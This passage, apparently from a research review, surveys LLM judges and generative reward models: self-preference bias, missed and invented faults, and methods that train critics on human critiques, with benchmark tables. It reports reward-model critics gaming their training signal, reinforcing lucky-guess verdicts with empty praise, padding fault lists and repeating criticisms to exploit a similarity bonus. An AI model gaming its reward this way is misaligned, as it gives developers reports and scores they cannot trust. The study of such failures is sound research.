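Ansari and colleagues also measured whether judges favor their own answers. Eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers without knowing which model had written them. All eight models favored their own answers, ranking them an average of 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. Differences in answer quality wouldn't explain this gap, because the judges were ranking the same answers.

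A judge may appear to prefer its own answers because it makes the same mistakes when answering and when judging. A model that has wrongly learned that a drug is the standard treatment will recommend that drug and then approve of answers that do the same. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for a related problem, the unreliability of judges on questions they can't answer themselves. When a judge had given a bad answer, they replaced it with a bad answer from another model and checked whether the judge still favored the replacement. This unreliability explained 89.6% of the self-preference in earlier experiments, and about half of the results lost statistical significance once they controlled for it.

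More capable models showed a larger excess preference for their own bad answers. On one set of general requests, Qwen 2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters showed no excess, but it was 4.9 points at 7 billion and 11.9 points at 32 billion. Reasoning before the verdict did little to reduce the bias, so having a judge write a critique first may not help either.

Familiar wording may explain much of judges' preference for answers from their own model family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested older open models as judges of answers from other models, including some in the same family, but never of their own answers. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 points more support from the judge in that family than from the other judges. Judges also favored text they found easy to predict, and accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%.

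In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed the influence of wording by having ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, choose story elements from a fixed list and then rate one another's choices. Self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. But judges gave a set of choices an average of about 4.9 out of 7 when it was labeled as their own and about 4.5 when it was labeled as another model's, whether or not the label was true. A developer can avoid this effect by not telling the critic who wrote an answer.

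This bias matters most when preference pairs contain answers from different models, as in UltraFeedback. During reinforcement learning, all the answers come from the same policy, so a bonus that applies equally to all of them cancels out. But some of the policy's answers are more predictable than others, so a preference for predictable wording doesn't cancel out and could teach the policy to write blander text.

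### Missed faults and invented ones

Critics miss real faults more often than they invent them, at least where researchers have measured both. *RPCBench* (2026) tested each of 11 models on 400 recommendation requests with a false or contradictory premise and 400 matching requests without one. On average, the models noticed the problem in 49.5% of the flawed requests and wrongly reported one in 0.55% of the sound ones. Lan and colleagues likewise found that overlooking errors was among the most common failures in written feedback.

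The 0.55% rate probably understates how often critics invent faults, because the models in *RPCBench* were handling ordinary requests. A critic prompted to describe an answer's weaknesses, as in *UltraFeedback*, is probably more likely to report some that don't exist. *MMPCBench* (2026), which tests models on flawed inputs that include images, found that models that catch more errors can also raise more false alarms. Rewriting the prompt to make a critic stricter may therefore increase both the errors it catches and the false alarms it raises.

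An invented fault can be worse for a reward model than a missed one. If a critique misses a fault, the reward model must score the answer without that help, but an invented fault may lead it to lower the score of a good answer. Invented faults can also be hard to spot. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that judges that rejected a correct answer usually reasoned their way to the mistake, for instance by deriving a slightly wrong rule. A reward model that has learned to lower scores in response to detailed objections would probably do the same with these.

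## Experiments that train the critic and compare it with its untuned start

Developers can train a critic to miss fewer faults and report fewer that aren't there. Researchers compare the trained critic with the model it started from to find out what developers lose by leaving the critic untuned. Some of the difference may come from better critiques, and some from practice at choosing the better response, which may raise accuracy even if the critiques don't improve. To separate the two effects, researchers need a third version trained only on verdicts.

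The first trained critics were built to write critiques for people to read, so the tests measured how good those critiques seemed. In 2023, Meta trained Shepherd, a 7-billion-parameter model, on online forum discussions and annotators' critiques. Human evaluators rated its critiques about as good as those of ChatGPT, which had no known critique training. When GPT-4, another untuned model, graded the critiques, Shepherd's average win rates against its competitors ranged from 53% to 87%.

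In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI's CriticGPT to find mistakes in code. Contractors inserted bugs into model-written programs, so the researchers knew which faults a critique should mention. On naturally occurring bugs, OpenAI's trainers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's 63% of the time, partly because they contained fewer trivial or imaginary complaints. When OpenAI made CriticGPT search more thoroughly for problems, it also reported more that didn't exist. The researchers did not test whether CriticGPT's critiques improved a reward model.

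### How verdict-only training rewards lucky guesses

Recent generative reward models mostly learn by reinforcement learning on preference labels, usually with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several assessments of the same pair, often eight, each with a critique and a verdict. The reward is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each assessment's reward, then makes every word of the above-average assessments more likely.

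Suppose five of the eight verdicts are right, but two of those five are lucky guesses. The average reward is 0.625, so all five assessments get an advantage of +0.375, and training reinforces the critiques behind the lucky guesses as much as the sound ones. In the audit of untuned critics, a quarter to a third of right verdicts came with flawed critiques.

Binghai Wang and colleagues found that this kind of training made a critic's reasons worse. Its rationale consistency, the share of annotators' reasons that it recovered, fell from 25.1% to 21.1%. On creative writing, which wasn't in the training data, it fell from 23.9% to 16.8%. The share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. An untuned model, DeepSeek-R1, classified the critic's reasons and matched them to the annotators', but grading errors are unlikely to explain a change this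 large.

An untuned critic can therefore give better reasons than the same model after training, even when the trained model picks the preferred response more often. This matters to developers who want to use the critiques themselves, for example to train another reward model.

### A bonus for agreeing with human critiques

Zongqi Wang and colleagues tried to fix this with a method called RM-NLHF, which adds a bonus for critiques that resemble an annotator's. GPT-5 mini, an untuned model, compares the main arguments of the two critiques and gives an F1 score *S*. The reward is

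$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda\,\mathbb{1}[S > 0.5] & \text{if the verdict is right} \end{cases}$$

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus. A critique with a wrong verdict earns nothing, however good its arguments. When the researchers dropped this rule, average accuracy fell by about 0.6 points, and the critiques' similarity to human ones stopped improving later in training.

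Most preference datasets contain no human critiques. Of the 164,062 pairs used for training, 36,255 came with one. For the others, a second model called MetaRM reads the pair and the critique and predicts the reward, R̂. A right verdict then earns

$$R' = 1 + \max(0,\ \hat R - 1)$$

MetaRM first trains on the untuned critic's critiques, which GPT-5 mini has compared with human critiques. It continues to train alongside the critic because it would otherwise become less accurate as the critic's writing changes.

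A smaller experiment tested MetaRM's contribution with human critiques for only half the pairs. The 7B critic averaged 53.5% accuracy when rewards on the other half depended only on its verdicts. Adding a fixed MetaRM raised this to 54.9%, and continuing to train MetaRM raised it to 55.5%. Rewarding critiques on only half the data gave lower accuracy than rewarding verdicts on all of it, which the researchers attribute to conflicting signals.

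The main experiment started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untuned | 52.1 |
| Trained on verdicts alone | 61.6 |
| Trained with the critique bonus and MetaRM | 63.4 |

The paper gives 64.8% for the last version, but its seven scores average 63.4%. With the corrected figure, training on verdicts added 9.4 points and the critique bonus another 1.9, so the untuned critic mainly lacked practice at judging. The correction also removes the evidence for the paper's choice to train MetaRM only on pairs with human critiques, since the alternative scored 63.3%, almost the same.

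Training with the full method raised a 32-billion-parameter critic's score from 66.7% to 73.0%. GPT-5 scored 74.6% on the same benchmarks with only a prompt. A developer with access to a much stronger model may be better off prompting it than training a smaller one, although each verdict may cost more.

The bonus also changed the critiques' wording. On a validation set, the critic trained with the bonus used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, while the verdict-only critic used 1,633. The first favored words such as "incorrect" and "unusable", and the second favored "clear" and "comprehensive". This fits the finding that verdict-only training encourages empty praise, though harsher words are not necessarily more accurate.

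The critic also learned to exploit the bonus. When the researchers rewarded recall alone, it listed as many faults as possible, and its benchmark scores fell. Under the F1 score, it eventually repeated the same criticism, so the researchers instructed GPT-5 mini to check for repetition first.

### Multiplying the two rewards

Binghai Wang and colleagues multiply a score for the reasons by the score for the verdict:

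$$R = R_{\text{rationale}} \times R_{\text{outcome}}, \qquad R_{\text{rationale}} = \frac{1}{|R_h|}\sum_k P@k\cdot\mathbb{1}(k)$$

Here |*R*<sub>h</sub>| is the number of reasons on the annotators' checklist. The indicator 𝟙(*k*) is 1 if the critic's *k*-th reason matches one on the checklist and 0 otherwise, and *P*@*k* is the share of the critic's first *k* reasons that match. Suppose the checklist has four reasons and the critic gives three, of which the first and third match. The critic scores (1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. It would score 0.50 if its two matching reasons came first, so the formula encourages it to put important reasons first.

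The earlier group of eight assessments shows how the two methods differ. The table assumes a bonus of 0.5 and a rationale score of 1 for sound critiques and 0 for lucky ones.

| Reward | Advantage of three sound critiques | Advantage of two lucky guesses | Advantage of three wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | +0.38 | +0.38 | −0.63 |
| Verdict plus bonus | +0.69 | +0.19 | −0.81 |
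| Verdict times reasons | +0.63 | −0.38 | −0.38 |

A bonus still encourages lucky guesses, though less than sound critiques. Multiplication discourages lucky guesses as much as wrong verdicts, but it equally discourages a critic from reaching the right verdict by finding a real fault that the annotators missed. This may be a substantial drawback, because annotators often notice different faults from one another.

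The reasons can't replace the verdict altogether. When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the critic gave verdicts that contradicted them.

The table compares the product with verdict-only training on the same data. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each word.

| Model | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict alone | 83.6 | 70.0 |
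| Qwen3-14B | Verdict times reasons | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict alone | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict times reasons | 87.1 | 82.0 |

Better reasons raised scores by two to three points on RM-Bench and six to nine on JudgeBench. The table has no scores for the untuned Qwen3 models, so it doesn't show how much training helped overall. Some of the apparent gain may come from avoiding harm done by training on verdicts alone. The 14B model trained that way scored 55.8% on JudgeBench's knowledge questions, little better than guessing, while the smaller 8B Fast-Slow model scored 61.9% on them after reasoning.

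Rationale consistency rose from 25.1% to 37.2% with the product, close to the best untuned model's roughly 40% in the same study. On creative writing it rose only from 23.9% to 25.3%. The critic seems to have learned a good deal from the human reasons about the kinds of pairs they covered, but on a new kind of task the reasons mainly prevented the decline caused by verdict-only training. Another untuned Qwen model matched the critic's reasons to the human ones during training, so its errors could have influenced what the critic learned.

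### Training on differences between the answers

*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar product to a more structured assessment. Its reward model lists specific differences between two answers and marks each as material or immaterial. It then turns the material differences into criteria, judges both answers on each criterion and picks the better one.

An untuned teacher, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, wrote the training examples in separate steps. When writing the criteria, it had the list of differences between the answers but not the full answers, which made it harder to invent criteria that favored one of them. Label filtering removed examples in which the teacher chose the wrong answer. Qwen3 models learned to imitate 50,000 of the remaining examples and were then trained with reinforcement learning on 5,000 pairs that they judged correctly in two to six of eight attempts.

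The table shows results on HelpSteer3. The third column gives the share of reference reasons that each model recovered, and the last column gives the rate of correct verdicts without matching evidence.

| Version | Accuracy | Reasons recovered | Right without evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, without training | 68.2 | 42.1 | 27.6 |
| After imitating the teacher | 74.5 | 68.3 | 10.8 |
| Then rewarded for verdicts | 75.1 | 54.1 | 22.5 |
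| Then rewarded for verdicts times reasons | 77.7 | 79.6 | 4.6 |

If the other models were trained from the prompted model, the full method gained 9.5 points, 6.3 of them from imitation. Reinforcement learning on verdicts added only 0.6 points to imitation and undid much of the improvement in the reasons. Reinforcement learning on the product added 3.2 points and also improved the reasons.

The 79.6% is not comparable with the 37.2% in Binghai Wang and colleagues' experiment. Qwen3.7-Max rewrote the human comments as differences and criteria, the format RIGHTDIFF had learned from another Qwen model. Some of the agreement may therefore come from a shared writing style.

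RM-Bench scores don't depend on a grader's view of the reasons. The 8B model scored 73.5% after imitation, 71.8% after verdict-only reinforcement learning and 76.1% with the product. On the easier RewardBench, verdict-only training raised its score from 84.2% to 85.4%. We would expect a fall on RM-Bench and a rise on RewardBench if the model had learned shortcuts, since RM-Bench includes wrong answers with an attractive style.

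### Extending a few human critiques to more data

*EnGRICH* is designed for datasets where few pairs have human critiques. Its training set had 12,000 HelpSteer3 pairs with critiques and 48,000 pairs with only a label. MetaRM would reduce each human critique to a single number, whereas EnGRICH also learns which points a good critique should make.

A rubric generator reads a pair and writes up to five such points, for example that the second answer miscalculates a product. A verifier then labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the critic's text. Both learn from human critiques that Qwen3.7-Max has converted into lists of points. With *m* points matched, *u* missing and *e* incorrect, a critique scores

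$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A critique that matches two points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 4/7, or 0.57. Leaving out the point it got wrong would raise the score to 0.67, so a false claim lowers the score more than an omission does. The reward is 1 + 0.5*q* for a right verdict and zero for a wrong one.

EnGRICH also uses the lists of points when all eight verdicts on a pair are wrong, since every reward is then zero and GRPO provides no training signal. It shows the model one of its critiques with the missed and incorrect points marked, but not the label, and has it try again. If the new verdict is right, the new assessment replaces the old one. The researchers didn't compare this with a second try without the marked critique, which can also succeed by luck.

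The rubric generator continues to train on the pairs that have only labels. Its reward is higher when critiques with correct verdicts score higher on its rubric points than those with incorrect ones.

The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks, six of which Zongqi Wang and colleagues also used.

| Version | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating human critiques | 61.4 | 65.2 |
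| Trained on verdicts alone | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| RM-NLHF, re-run | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| Verdict times reasons, re-run | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

Verdict-only training added 3.0 points to Qwen and 4.3 to Gemma, and the full method added another 3.3 and 2.9. The two gains were about equal, unlike in Zongqi Wang and colleagues' experiment. Their starting model scored only 52.1%, barely above guessing on several benchmarks, so it had more to gain from training.

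Nearly half of Qwen's gain from verdict-only training came from RewardBench 2, where its score rose from 52.3% to 62.3%. It gained only 0.6 points on each of two writing benchmarks. EnGRICH added a further 2.4 and 5.1 points on these, which suggests that human reasons are most useful where training a critic on verdicts alone helps little.

Neither of the earlier methods clearly beat verdict-only training in the re-runs. The multiplicative reward needs human reasons, so its re-run used only the 12,000 pairs that had them. Matching verdict-only training on Qwen with a fifth of the data is a respectable result. RM-NLHF used all 60,000 pairs, so its tiny gain on Qwen and small loss on Gemma are a more serious failure to reproduce the earlier improvement. The re-runs also used different models and training settings from the originals, and developers of a new method may tune its competitors less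 carefully.

An experiment that removed parts of EnGRICH shows that its advantage depends on continuing to train the rubric generator. When the generator was frozen after training on human critiques, Gemma averaged 66.7%, lower than with verdict-only training. The labels therefore also contribute to the gain by training the generator on which points predict the winner. The generator writes without access to the label, but it may still learn to write points that favor the likely winner instead of those a careful reader would make.

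Removing the reward for *q* lowered Gemma's average from 70.3% to 68.2% and raised the share of correct verdicts with flawed critiques from 17.1% to 25.8%. This is fairly good evidence that the reward improves the critiques as well as the verdicts. The critiques were graded by GPT-5.5, an untuned model, but it compared them with human critiques, which models do more reliably than judging critiques with no reference.

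### Effects on the trained policy

Three of these projects used their critics as reward models to train a policy. The table compares the results from two of them with results from critics trained on verdicts alone.

| Experiment | Test | Policy before training | Verdict-only critic | Critic also trained on reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binghai Wang and colleagues | Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 12.6 | 19.1 | 21.2 |
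| Binghai Wang and colleagues | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 41.1 | 62.0 | 69.1 |
| *EnGRICH* | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 39.6 | 40.5 | 42.8 |
| *EnGRICH* | IFEval | 84.8 | 83.7 | 87.1 |

The seven-point gain in creative writing is well outside the reported margins of error, but the two-point gain on hard prompts is not. A model grades the answers in every test except IFEval, which uses programs to check whether answers follow precise instructions, so the 3.3-point gain there doesn't depend on a model's grading.

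Zongqi Wang and colleagues compared a policy trained with their critic to one trained with a verdict-only critic. The first won 52.3% of contests and the second won 39.4%, with the rest tied. These are averages over four untuned judges. The lead was 23 points with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, but less than six with either Kimi K2.5 or Qwen3-Max. The winning policy's answers were shorter, so length doesn't explain its success.

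The best-of-N results on programming problems, where tests can check the answers, are more striking. The policy solved 77.1% of HumanEval+ problems without selection. Having the verdict-only critic choose among eight answers lowered this to 75.0%, while using the critic trained with human critiques raised it to 86.0%.

None of these experiments used the untuned critic as the reward model. They show that better reasons make a trained critic more useful, but they don't measure how much worse a policy performs when the critic is untuned.

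The closest comparison comes from Chen and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on preferences from different sources. The starting model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 36.2%. Preferences from RIGHTDIFF raised it to 42.5%, and preferences from a scalar Skywork reward model raised it to 41.5%, so most of the benefit did not require written reasons. Preferences from the "AI Judge" baseline lowered it to 33.4%.

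### Human-written text as a training target

RM-NLHF, the multiplied reward and EnGRICH all use human critiques to score a critic's text, either directly or through a second model. A simpler approach is to train the critic to imitate human critiques. *EnGRICH* includes this as a baseline, and it left Qwen3-4B slightly worse than the untuned model.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Zhilin Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) tested imitation on a much larger model. Three to five annotators compared each pair of answers and wrote a justification for their preference. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on 6,766 pairs. One version learned to write a justification followed by a verdict, and another learned only to name the winner. The table compares the RewardBench results of both versions, the untuned model, and a scalar reward model trained on the same pairs.

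| Version | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned judge | 97.2 | 70.2 | 82.8 | 86.0 | 84.0 |
| Writes a human-style justification, then a verdict | 94.4 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 | 88.1 |
| Names the winner only | 96.1 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 | 90.0 |
| Scalar, standard Bradley-Terry loss | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 | 91.5 |

Training on labels alone raised the score six points above the untuned model's, but adding justifications to the training lowered it by nearly two. Most of the loss was in Reasoning, where the model that wrote justifications scored slightly below its untuned start. This is probably because annotators don't write down all the checking behind their conclusions, so a model that imitates their notes learns to state conclusions without doing the checking that would make them reliable.

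This experiment trained the model to imitate the justifications and didn't reward accurate ones, so its result doesn't contradict the gains that the 2026 work found from human reasons. Knowing how strong each preference was helped more than the text did. With that information and some further refinements, the scalar model reached 94.1%.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *MM-RLHF* that annotators' notes became more useful when a model rewrote them. Their 7-billion-parameter reward model judges answers to questions about images and videos. More than 50 annotators scored and ranked answers and wrote brief notes explaining their judgments. GPT-4o expanded the notes into critiques, with instructions not to add new claims. The reward model learned to write these critiques and to score answers after reading them.

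The main measure was the share of test questions for which a model ranked every pair of answers correctly. A scalar reward model did this for about 50% of the questions. Learning from the original human notes improved the result by 5%, and learning from the expanded versions by 17%. The test had only 170 pairs, so both gains are uncertain, but the gap between them suggests that the form of a critique matters as well as its content.

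The comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from people. Measuring this would require a version in which GPT-4o wrote critiques without seeing the human notes. The paper reports that GPT-4o was much worse than human experts at comparing these answers, so the notes probably supplied judgments that GPT-4o would have missed. GPT-4o may also have added knowledge of its own despite its instructions.

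In a final test, Zhang and colleagues gave the reward model human critiques of the test answers in place of its own, and it ranked about 90% correctly. This suggests that poor critiques caused much of its remaining error. But the people who wrote these critiques had also scored and ranked the answers, so the critiques could reveal which answer they had ranked higher. An untuned critic doesn't have those rankings, so even a perfect one might not bring the reward model to 90%.
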